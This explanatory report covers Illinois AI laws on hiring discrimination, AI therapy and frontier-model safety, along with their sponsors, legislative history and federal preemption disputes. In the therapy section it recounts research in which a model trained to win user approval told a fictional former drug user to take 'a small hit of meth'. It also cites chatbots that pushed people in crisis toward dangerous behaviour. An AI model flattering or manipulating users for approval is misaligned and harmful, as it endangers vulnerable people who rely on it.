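# Illinois state legislators behind AI laws on hiring, therapy chatbots and frontier safety

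## The sponsors, their bills and how Illinois makes law

Between August 2024 and July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed three Illinois laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that a handful of state legislators had led through the General Assembly. One governs how employers use AI in decisions about workers, and another limits AI in psychotherapy. The newest puts safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models and revived much of a bill that had stalled the year before. In the table, HB marks a bill that began in the House of Representatives and SB one that began in the Senate. The chief sponsor is the legislator who leads a bill in one chamber.

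| Bill | Subject | House chief sponsor | Senate chief sponsor | Fate | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3773 | AI in employment decisions | Jaime Andrade | Javier Cervantes | Became law August 9, 2024 (Public Act 103-0804) | January 1, 2026 |
| HB 1806 | AI in therapy | Bob Morgan | Ram Villivalam | Became law August 1, 2025 (Public Act 104-0054) | August 1, 2025 |
| HB 3506 | Safety of the most powerful AI models | Daniel Didech | None | Stalled in the House Rules Committee since April 11, 2025; no floor vote | Never |
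| SB 315 | Safety of the most powerful AI models | Daniel Didech | Mary Edly-Allen | Became law July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

### The sponsors

All six chief sponsors are Democrats, and their party controls the legislature. Democrats held a 78 to 40 House majority going into the 2026 elections, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois State House Primary Election Results 2026* (2026).

Jaime Andrade Jr. has represented the 40th House District, in Chicago, since 2013. Before that, he spent thirteen years as a legislative aide at the Chicago City Council, according to BallotReady's *Jaime M. Andrade Jr*. He filed HB 3773 in February 2023 and led it until it became law eighteen months later. The Senate rewrote the bill with an amendment filed by Sen. Javier Cervantes. A day later, in May 2024, Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid became its chief co-sponsor, the rank just below chief sponsor.

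Andrade will not be in the next legislature. Community organizer Miguel Alvelo-Rivera beat him in the Democratic primary on March 17, 2026, by 55.7 percent to 44.3 percent, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026). Alvelo-Rivera has headed the Latino Union of Chicago. He said in Ballotpedia's *Miguel Alvelo Rivera* survey that he organized domestic workers and day laborers there.

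Little suggests that AI decided the race. In These Times' *Betting Against Increased Taxes, DraftKings Is Spending Big on Illinois State Races* traced more than $220,000 of outside spending for Andrade to a political committee funded by the betting company DraftKings, and linked it to a fight over the state's tax on bets. The union Local 1600 said outside spending exceeded two million dollars and named Meta, which develops AI, among the spenders. But the union backed Alvelo-Rivera, and its figure doesn't separate Meta's spending from that of DraftKings and a third donor.

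Bob Morgan, of Highwood in Chicago's northern suburbs, sponsored the therapy bill, HB 1806. He ran unopposed in the 58th House District in 2020, according to GameTimePA's *2020 Illinois State House Election Results*. His stated reason for the bill was that people in crisis had turned to AI without realizing it and "were pushed toward dangerous, even lethal, behaviors", as quoted in NewDEAL's *Illinois Representative Bob Morgan Regulates AI Use in Mental Health*. His Senate partner, Ram Villivalam, is a healthcare consultant who has held the 8th Senate District since January 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *Ram Villivalam*. Villivalam was on the ballot again in November 2026, against the Republican Vince Romano.

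Daniel Didech is the only legislator who led two of the four bills. He has represented the 59th House District since January 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Didech*, and sought re-election in 2026. His own bill on the most powerful models, HB 3506, never left the House. A year later he led SB 315 in the House after Mary Edly-Allen had led it in the Senate.

Edly-Allen had already worked on AI legislation, joining HB 1806 as a chief co-sponsor in April 2025, two days after it reached the Senate. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists Morgan, Rashid, Villivalam and Cervantes, who sponsored the earlier bills, as sponsors of SB 315, but not Andrade. Rep. Norine Hammond, one of SB 315's Republican chief co-sponsors, lost her own primary in March 2026. She and Andrade can stay in office until January 13, 2027, when the terms of all current House members end.

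### From filing to signature

HB 1806 took the ordinary route. Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* gives the dates. Morgan filed the bill on January 27, 2025. It had its first reading the next day, a formality in which the clerk announces the title, and went to the Rules Committee, which decides whether a bill gets a hearing and before which committee but does not examine its merits. In late February the Rules Committee sent it to the Health Care Licenses Committee, a substantive committee, meaning one that takes testimony and votes on a bill's content. That committee adopted two amendments and approved the bill 14 to 0 on March 12. Second reading, when the whole House can amend a bill, came on March 18. The House passed the bill 105 to 0 on April 7 at third reading, which is the floor vote.

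The bill then went through the same steps in the Senate, where the Assignments Committee does what the Rules Committee does in the House. A Senate committee changed the definition of artificial intelligence and other wording, and the full Senate passed the bill 56 to 0. Both chambers must approve an identical text, so HB 1806 returned to the House for a vote on the Senate's changes, a step called concurrence. The House concurred on May 30 by 112 to 0, with one member voting "present", and Pritzker signed the bill on August 1. SB 315 did not need concurrence because the House passed the Senate's version unchanged.

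Every Illinois bill opens with an enacting clause, a fixed statement that the people of the state enact what follows. An amendment can replace everything after that clause, so a bill's contents can change entirely while it keeps its number and its place in the process.

HB 3773 changed substantially through amendment. Andrade's original bill restricted the use of race and ZIP codes in predictive software for hiring and consumer credit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* shows that Cervantes's Senate amendment dropped the credit provisions and extended the rest to AI discrimination against any group protected by the state's employment law. The House had passed the first version with no votes against. Its Labor and Commerce Committee recommended the amended version 28 to 0, but the full House concurred by 100 to 15.

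Sen. Don Harmon, the Senate president, filed SB 315 in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", as a placeholder that the leadership might use later. It had cleared a committee and second reading by March 2025, then sat until May 2026, when Edly-Allen became chief sponsor and filed amendments that replaced its entire contents with an AI safety bill. Because the bill didn't have to start at first reading, as a new one would have, it went from her first amendment to final passage in the House in sixteen days.

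Bills stall when they miss the deadlines each chamber sets for committee action and floor votes. Under House Rule 19(a), a bill that misses a deadline goes back to the Rules Committee and stays there unless the committee releases it. HB 3773 went back in March 2023, but it came out in January 2024 and was law by August. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* shows a 7 to 4 committee vote in March 2025, then second reading, then re-referral under Rule 19(a) on April 11. The only later entry is from January 2026, when Rep. Matt Hanson signed on as a co-sponsor.

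HB 3506 is about to run out of time in any case. It belongs to the 104th General Assembly, and the Illinois Constitution treats each General Assembly as one continuous body for the two years of a House term. Bills carry over from the first year to the second but not into the next General Assembly, which convenes on the second Wednesday of January, January 13 in 2027. A legislator who still wants to pass HB 3506 after that day must file it again under a new number. The change of General Assembly does not affect the three enacted laws.

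### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has passed no statute that overrides, or preempts, state AI laws. President Trump tried to get a similar result with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding in BEAD, the federal program for extending broadband. Beecher Local's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’* (2025) reported Trump's argument that investors would walk away if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states".

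Two of the laws in the table already existed when Trump signed the order, and CILFM's *Illinois Lawmakers Push Back on Trump Order Targeting State AI Laws* listed Illinois's rules on employment decisions and mental health care among those the order could affect. Pritzker's spokesperson called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach", according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. Six months later, with SB 315 on the governor's desk, Edly-Allen responded, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*.

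Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has repeatedly objected to the order on the legal ground that a president cannot cancel a state statute. He seems to be right, and the order reflects this limit by sending the attorney general to court, since only a court or Congress can do what the president wants. The White House also said it would spare state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Illinois could try to argue that HB 1806 is one of those laws.

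In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power. If this theory succeeds, HB 3773 would be the most exposed of the Illinois laws, because it deals with discrimination by AI systems, as Colorado's act did.

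Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court, which is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's suit. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's federal moves, which runs to November 29, 2026, mentions no federal suit against an Illinois AI law. One could still exist, but the account would probably have included it.

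Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have narrowed. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden those laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Leading members of both parties attacked it. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law or rules for those who only deploy or use AI.

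That wording would probably spare HB 3773, which binds employers, and most of HB 1806, which binds therapists and anyone who offers therapy. It directly covers SB 315, whose main duties for developers are to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents, though it is unclear whether a law signed in July 2026 would count as "new". Trahan has since moved toward what she calls "floor preemption". Under the outline she published on November 19, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so her version has the better prospects there. Someone would still have to decide whether Illinois's law is more protective than the federal one, and Broadband Breakfast lists that among the open questions.

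### The governor's AI cabinet

Pritzker has used the lack of federal law as an argument for state action. When he signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar and that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). On September 22, 2026, he also created an Illinois AI Cabinet by Executive Order 2026-07.

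The cabinet is advisory and cannot regulate. Its members are unpaid and will draft policy proposals through 2027, according to *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet in Illinois amid calls for greater regulation* (Szalinski, 2026). According to the governor's press release, reproduced in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026), the cabinet would include senior officials from eight state agencies, along with academic and other outside experts whom he would name in the following weeks.

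Two of those agencies have roles in the laws described here. The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the therapy law, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency will run the incident reporting that SB 315 requires. The Department of Human Rights (IDHR), which handles complaints under HB 3773, is not on the list. The cabinet's tasks also focus more on emergencies and infrastructure than on discrimination. They include plans for AI-related incidents and the protection of water systems, schools and public buildings.

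The release also calls for the cabinet to study measures that go well beyond the four bills. One would make tax breaks and permits for data centers depend on safety standards. Another is strict liability for harm that AI causes, under which a company would owe damages even without proof that it had been careless. Most such measures would need a bill, and so a sponsor in each chamber.

Events outside Illinois partly explain the timing. A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had spent that month warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Armentrout's *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats* places the order in the context of that publicity and of the 2028 presidential race, in which several likely candidates want to be seen as serious about AI and Pritzker has done little to rule himself out.

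## Hiring: HB 3773 and discrimination by AI

Since January 1, 2026, HB 3773 has made Illinois employers liable if the AI they use in decisions about workers puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if no one intended it. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for these decisions, but the state has not yet issued the rules explaining how.

### How the bill changed

Illinois already had a law on AI in hiring, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019, which requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before AI analyzes their recorded interviews. State Rep. Jaime Andrade followed it up in 2021 with HB 53. According to his *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, HB 53 requires employers to provide demographic information on the applicants whom AI software advances or rejects for first-round interviews.

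The direct predecessor of HB 3773 was another of Andrade's bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1811* (2021). It would have stopped companies that use predictive analytics in lending or hiring from including any information that correlates with an applicant's race or ZIP code. Taken literally, that would have excluded a great deal of information, because in a segregated city a person's school, job history and shopping habits all correlate with race to some degree.

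HB 3773 was narrower when Andrade filed it in 2023. Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023) would have barred employers that used "predictive data analytics" from rejecting applicants because of their race, or because of their ZIP code as a proxy for race. The term meant using machine-learning algorithms to analyze a person's behavior statistically. The bill set a similar rule for consumer credit. Anyone who used such analytics to judge the creditworthiness of more than 50 Illinois residents a year would also have needed procedures to keep risk factors tied to race or ZIP code out of decisions to reject them.

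Andrade's *Amendment to House Bill 3773* (Illinois General Assembly, 2024) redefined the analytics as a way of "predicting outcomes" and reworded a clause that allowed employers to use them to support a diverse workforce. The House passed this version 106 to 0 on April 19, 2024, with one member voting "present".

The Senate Judiciary Committee split 6 to 3 on the bill on May 8, according to the Illinois General Assembly. On May 15 it backed Cervantes's replacement text 9 to 0, and the full Senate passed the bill 57 to 0 the same day. The new text mainly restricts a tool's output, whereas Andrade's version had restricted the information an employer could feed into it.

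The replacement dropped the diversity clause along with the credit rules, and the enacted subdivision contains no permission to use analytics to promote diversity. Danielle Kays, an employment lawyer, nevertheless listed that use as allowed by the act in slides hosted by the Illinois Human Rights Commission (Kays (2026), in *Cracking the Code*). The House accepted the Senate's text on May 24, and Pritzker signed it on August 9.

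Andrade continued to describe the credit rules as if they had stayed in the bill. After the signing, the Illinois House Democrats published a release in which his office promised better protection for "families applying for loans or credit". The release also claimed that the law would ban the use of neighborhood demographics and websites visited in employment or credit applications. In September, a local newspaper from Citizen Newspaper Group printed the same text under the title *Andrade Measure Protecting Consumers from AI-based Discrimination Becomes Law*.

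Those claims were wrong. The act does not regulate lenders, and ZIP codes are the only data it names. Andrade's press release on the bill's final passage in May had made much the same claim, so his office was probably reusing text written for the earlier version. State Senator Javier Cervantes mentioned only employment when he promoted the bill that month.

### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* adds a few lines, subdivision (L), to the list of civil rights violations in the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general anti-discrimination law.

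It applies to employers. AGORA's *Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2024), an unofficial copy of the act, defines employers to include anyone with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 or more weeks in a year. State and local governments count regardless of size. The company that builds or sells the AI tool is not liable under (L) unless it is also the employer.

HB 3773 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers chatbots and much simpler programs, such as one that learns from past hires how to rank résumés. Software that only applies a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a driver's license, probably isn't covered because it doesn't infer anything.

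The law covers decisions about recruitment, hiring, promotion, renewal, selection for training or apprenticeship, discipline, discharge, tenure, and the terms and conditions of employment. An employer may not use AI in these decisions if it "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class, such as race, sex, age or disability. A worker therefore does not have to show that the employer meant to discriminate.

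The act's wording doesn't clearly cover job applicants. It protects "employees", and its definition of the word includes people applying for apprenticeships but doesn't mention people applying for ordinary jobs. Since the list of decisions it covers starts with recruitment and hiring, legislators almost certainly meant to protect applicants, and IDHR reads the act that way. An employer could still argue otherwise in an early lawsuit.

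A separate ban stops employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. An employer could still use them for another purpose, such as estimating commuting time, but the first ban would apply if AI made the estimates and using them had a discriminatory effect. The ZIP-code ban is also worded loosely enough that it might cover employers who don't use AI.

An employer also violates the act if it fails to notify an employee that it is using AI for the purposes the act describes. The Human Rights Act already required employers to post a notice of workers' general rights, and it gives them 30 days to correct a lapse. Subdivision (L) gives them no such grace period.

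A worker who suspects a violation first files a charge, or formal allegation, with IDHR. The department investigates, and if it finds substantial evidence, it can file a complaint with the Human Rights Commission, which hears such cases. According to Kays, workers can also sue privately after filing a charge, and possible remedies include back pay, lost benefits, damages for emotional harm and attorneys' fees. IDHR can also open a charge itself, which matters because rejected applicants rarely know how a tool treated others.

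Kays named no case under the new law in April 2026, and neither did the law firm Seyfarth in an update that June. That is weak evidence that none existed, because a charge filed since January could be under investigation without any public sign.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses AI to screen résumés, and the tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 36 of 100 from another. The second group's pass rate is 0.6 times the first group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a discriminatory effect. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach that ratio.

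HB 3773 does not include the four-fifths rule or any other numerical threshold. Whether an employer's ratio is above or below 0.8 would not automatically determine whether it violated the Illinois law.

An investigator would probably also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. With ten in each group, if six passed in one and four in the other, the ratio of pass rates would be 0.67, also below four-fifths, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

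The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is trying to rescind. The EEOC planned final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change HB 3773, but employers would lose their most familiar benchmark.

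The employer's defense is less clear. Under federal law, an employer can justify a selection method with unequal results by showing that the method is related to the job and necessary to the business. Subdivision (L) contains no such defense. Read literally, it could make the employer liable for the 60–36 result even if the tool was very good at picking people who could do the work. A court might still decide that "discrimination" implies the federal defense.

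### The 2026 law on discriminatory effect

In 2026 legislators wrote that defense into a different section of the Human Rights Act. SB 3777, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, became law on July 31, 2026, and takes effect on June 1, 2027. Sen. Adriane Johnson led it in the Senate and Rep. Justin Slaughter in the House. It was far more divisive than HB 3773. LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026) lists 34 sponsors, all Democrats, a House vote of 72 to 38 and a final Senate vote of 41 to 14.

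SB 3777 was mainly a response to changes in federal policy. In *IDHR, State Senator Adriane Johnson Announce Legislation to Strengthen Anti-Discrimination Protections* (2026), the Illinois Department of Human Rights and Johnson presented the bill as a remedy for eroding federal protections. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to reevaluate their use of discriminatory-effect claims. The EEOC has since declined to investigate such charges and dropped several lawsuits, according to *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (Christlieb, Topic and colleagues, 2026). Workers can still bring these claims themselves under federal law, but SB 3777 lets them bring claims under state law without relying on the EEOC.

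The new section, 2-103.5, covers any "criteria or methods" that employers, employment agencies or unions use in employment decisions. SB 3777 never mentions AI, but a screening tool would surely count as a method. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744*, the employer in the 60–36 example would have to show that the tool was job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeded, the applicant could still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with a less discriminatory effect. A different test that found equally good workers while passing 50 applicants from the second group might be enough.

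SB 3777 did not amend subdivision (L), and its defense applies to criteria or methods challenged "under this Section". So from June 2027, an applicant could bring two claims over the same tool, only one of which has a written defense. Courts may well read the two provisions together, since it would be odd for legislators to allow the defense for a paper test but deny it for an AI test. Until a court does so, HB 3773 may be the stricter law.

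SB 3777 also bars lenders and credit card companies from using criteria with a discriminatory effect unless those criteria are necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest that no less discriminatory practice could serve. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) calls the law's timing notable given the spread of automated underwriting, and predicts disputes over how lenders validate their models. Loan applicants will thus get some of the protection that Andrade's office announced in 2024, but through a different bill and almost three years later.

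### The unfinished rules on notice

HB 3773 specifies almost nothing about what a notice must contain, and it requires IDHR to set rules on when and how employers must give one. The department showed a first draft of the rules to employers and other interested groups in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect. According to the law firm Ogletree, the draft would have required employers to give notice whenever AI output influenced or facilitated a covered decision, and to keep records of that use for four years.

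IDHR published a formal proposal on May 15, 2026. It kept most of the draft but cut the record-keeping period to three years and no longer required notices to quote the statute. Under the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), a notice would have had to give:

- the AI system's developer, and its product name and vendor if it has them
- the employment decision it influences
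- its purpose and the kinds of personal data it collects or processes
- the types of jobs involved
- a contact person for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation, and how to do so

Employers would have had to give the notice to current employees and their unions every year, and again within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated system. They would also have had to include it in job postings and handbooks, and post it on their websites and where they usually put up workplace notices. The notice would have had to be in plain language and in the languages their workers commonly speak.

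Under the proposal, employers would have had to give notice if, for example, they used AI to scan résumés for particular terms, analyze faces or voices in interviews, or aim job advertisements at particular groups. They would also have had to give notice if they used it to score productivity for use in discipline, or to assign shifts or tasks affecting pay. An employer would not have had to give notice if it used AI only to design a job posting, or if it did not use its software's AI features in these decisions.

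IDHR withdrew the proposal on June 2, less than three weeks after publishing it, and canceled the public hearing planned for June 10. It said it needed to keep working with other state agencies and gave no new timetable, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Kilpatrick's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Issues Proposed Rules on AI Notice Requirements* (2026) adds that the department would still accept comments. The department doesn't seem to have published a replacement.

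The act itself requires employers to give notice, so that duty remains in force. For now, they must comply without any official explanation of what counts as sufficient notice.

### Objections from employers and workers

Employers' most obvious complaint, uncertainty about notice, is fair. Their lawyers also think IDHR's approach is too broad. Seyfarth warned that the proposal would reach AI that plays "even a peripheral role" in a decision, including output incidental to a human's judgment. That seems overstated, since the proposal exempted uses "merely incidental to the employment decision", although it didn't explain where incidental use ends.

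The small-business association NFIB objected to the cost. Its Illinois director, Noah Finley, told IDHR in December 2025 that the draft put unreasonable burdens on the group's members (NFIB, 2025). In the May proposal, the department replied that it did not expect substantial costs and that its approach was the "least intrusive method" of carrying out the law. But it also listed the costs as "unknown" and cited no studies, so neither side has offered much evidence.

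Employers can also point out that the law gives them no safe harbor, meaning no set of steps that would protect them from liability. It requires no bias audit, as Ogletree notes, and so sets no standard for a good one. An employer that tests its tool every month is as liable for a discriminatory effect as one that never tests. The argument for this approach is that an audit certificate doesn't help an applicant whom a biased tool has rejected. Testing still lets the employer find and fix a problem before anyone files a charge.

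The lack of required audits makes discrimination harder for workers to prove. Each rejected applicant in the 60–36 example would see only their own rejection and could not calculate the ratio, and HB 3773 does not require the employer to calculate or publish it. IDHR's power to investigate partly solves this problem, and existing rules require an employer to preserve relevant evidence once it has received a charge. But someone has to suspect the tool first, so the missing notice rules matter to workers as well as employers.

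Workers might also object that vendors escape liability for tools they sell to many employers. The withdrawn rules would have treated a third party as an employer if it exercised control over the employer's decisions. They might have covered a recruiter that runs the whole screening process, but probably not a company that only licenses software.

The law also gives workers no right to have a person review an AI decision. Cervantes argued for the bill by saying that employment should not depend on "the click of a button on a machine", but an employer that gives notice may still let software make the whole decision, as long as the results do not discriminate. Requiring human review might have changed little in practice, because a manager could meet the requirement by approving every recommendation.

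## Therapy: HB 1806 and the limits on AI counselling

HB 3773 lets employers use AI in decisions about workers if they give notice and the results do not discriminate. HB 1806 is stricter because it forbids one use of AI altogether. Since August 1, 2025, it has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can still use AI for paperwork and some other supporting work.

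### How the bill arose

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL), which has more than 5,000 active members, describes HB 1806 as its initiative in *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*. Kyle Hillman, who directs the chapter's legislative work, said that some AI products "look like therapy, talk like therapy" but operate outside the profession's ethical standards. The chapter worked on the bill with legislators and with IDFPR, which licenses therapists.

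Morgan, the bill's House sponsor, objected both to the danger for people in crisis and to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". IDFPR (2025) cited a news report in which a chatbot therapist advised a fictional former drug user to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week.

That example is weaker than it sounds, because no company was selling the chatbot. It comes from an experiment in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to win approval from simulated users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The experiment does show how training a model to please people can make it dangerous to vulnerable ones.

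The bill became stricter about AI as it moved through the legislature. The version Morgan introduced, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, reserved therapy for licensed professionals in a sentence that did not mention AI. Amendments added the words "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence". *Bill Status for HB 1806* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) lists House amendments that also added a ban on detecting emotions and a consent rule for recorded sessions. The final text uses the definition of AI that HB 3773 had added to the Human Rights Act.

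No legislator voted against the bill in committee or on the floor. Pritzker signed it on Friday, August 1, 2025, but some legal articles, such as National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), give the date as August 4. That date probably comes from IDFPR's press release, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), which came out the following Monday.

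### What the act allows and forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. Those who may provide it include licensed psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and psychiatric nurses.

A House amendment removed physicians from the list. Read literally, the act would therefore stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. They more likely meant to exempt physicians from the act's limits on AI, but the wording doesn't do that cleanly.

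For licensed professionals, the act sorts tasks into three groups:

| Type of task | Examples in the act | May a therapist use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Scheduling, billing, insurance claims, messages about logistics | Yes |
| Supplementary support | Client records and therapy notes, analysis of anonymized data, finding referrals | Yes, but with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
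| Therapeutic communication | Exploring a client's feelings, giving guidance, offering reassurance, setting goals with the client | AI may not interact directly with the client in this way |

Where the act requires consent, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree explicitly, on paper or electronically, and can withdraw consent later. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent.

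A therapist may let AI draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may never make therapeutic decisions independently. It also may not "detect emotions or mental states", even if the therapist reviews the results.

The act exempts religious counseling and peer support, but these exemptions don't easily cover chatbots, because the act defines religious counseling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. It also exempts publicly available self-help and educational material, as long as the material doesn't claim to offer therapy.

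IDFPR can investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances, and the violator has 60 days to pay. The department's order has the force of a court judgment. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company whose app has a thousand Illinois users might have committed one violation or a thousand. The act also gives harmed users no right to sue, as Moen (2026) notes in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for the app maker Veisund.

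### Three cases

Therapists may use AI to draft their notes, since the act counts therapy notes as supplementary support. If the software works from a recording or transcript, the client must consent first. The act requires no consent if the therapist types a rough summary and AI tidies it up, although the therapist is still responsible for what the software does with the data. A tool can presumably record that a client reported feeling anxious, but the therapist may not use it to infer anxiety from the client's voice, because that is detecting an emotion.

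The act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering an app as an AI therapist, even for free. Hiring a licensed therapist to supervise the app would not make it legal, because a licensed professional must conduct the therapy and may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients.

Calling the same app a "wellness coach" might not help the company either, because a service to "improve" mental health is still therapy under the act. The company could argue that its app is self-help material, which is exempt. A book of breathing exercises clearly qualifies, but it is unclear under the act whether a program that holds a conversation does.

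The act is least clear about how it applies when someone asks a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, for comfort after a breakup. It lists reassuring a person in distress as an example of therapeutic communication. But the definition covers only exchanges "in a clinical or professional setting", and the ban on leaving such exchanges to AI applies to licensed professionals. The chatbot's developer breaks the law only if it provides or offers therapy.

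Whether the act bans a chatbot conversation depends on the conversation's purpose, but the act doesn't specify whose purpose matters. The developer may intend to provide a general assistant while the user intends to treat their depression. A single comforting reply is probably legal. It is much harder to distinguish a banned app from a general chatbot that leads a user through weeks of exercises for depression, especially if the developer advertises it as good for talking through problems.

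### Enforcement, companies and other states

*Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that IDFPR relies on complaints from the public to enforce the act. The department does not seem to have announced a fine or published detailed guidance in the act's first sixteen months, though it could be investigating complaints without announcing it.

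Some companies responded before being fined. Ash, an app designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois until the requirements became clearer. Earkick had described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor", but by September 2025 it was calling it a "chatbot for self care", according to the Associated Press. Earkick may have been responding to several states' laws, and a new label does not change how a chatbot answers someone in crisis.

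Other states have followed Illinois, though fewer than some lists include. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen's October 2026 list omits Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, for a total of six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. Moen included only laws he could read in an official source, which may explain part of the difference.

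Rhode Island's law, in force since June 22, 2026, follows the Illinois act most closely, copying its structure almost word for word, according to Moen. Vermont passed its own version the same month. Nevada's ban took effect a month before the Illinois act. It forbids companies from presenting an AI system as a therapist or offering one programmed to do a therapist's work, with fines of up to $15,000. Tennessee bars only the advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional.

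Utah regulates mental health chatbots rather than banning them. Companies must disclose that users are talking to AI, and they may not sell users' health information or target advertisements based on what users type. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defense. Utah's approach would let a company like Ash operate while giving users some protection that the Illinois act doesn't spell out for apps.

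California considered a bill much like Morgan's. Ibarra (2026) reported in September, in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, that Sen. Steve Padilla wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. Under Padilla's SB 903, a licensed professional would have had to validate AI-generated advice, according to So (2026) in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*. By late October, Moen listed California's AI therapy bill as vetoed.

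### The 2026 bills on chatbots and mental health

Illinois legislators next tried to regulate the chatbots that HB 1806 handles worst. On May 21, 2026, the state Senate passed a package of eight bills on AI and technology, including SB 316, led by Sen. Laura Ellman. The Illinois Senate Democrats said that teenagers and young adults had confided suicidal thoughts to chatbots without any person being alerted.

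Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, the version that passed the Senate, covers AI "companions". These are products that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. Their operators would have to:

- detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 lifeline
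- take reasonable measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm
- remind users at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human
- publish how many users they referred to crisis services in the previous year

SB 316 would also let people sue for actual damages, which HB 1806 does not.

The bill would also add an exemption to HB 1806. Ellman's last change, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* (2026), limited the exemption to a chatbot that follows the new rules and "does not provide therapy or psychotherapy services". This would settle very little, because a chatbot that doesn't provide therapy is already outside HB 1806, and the bill wouldn't define when comforting a user becomes therapy.

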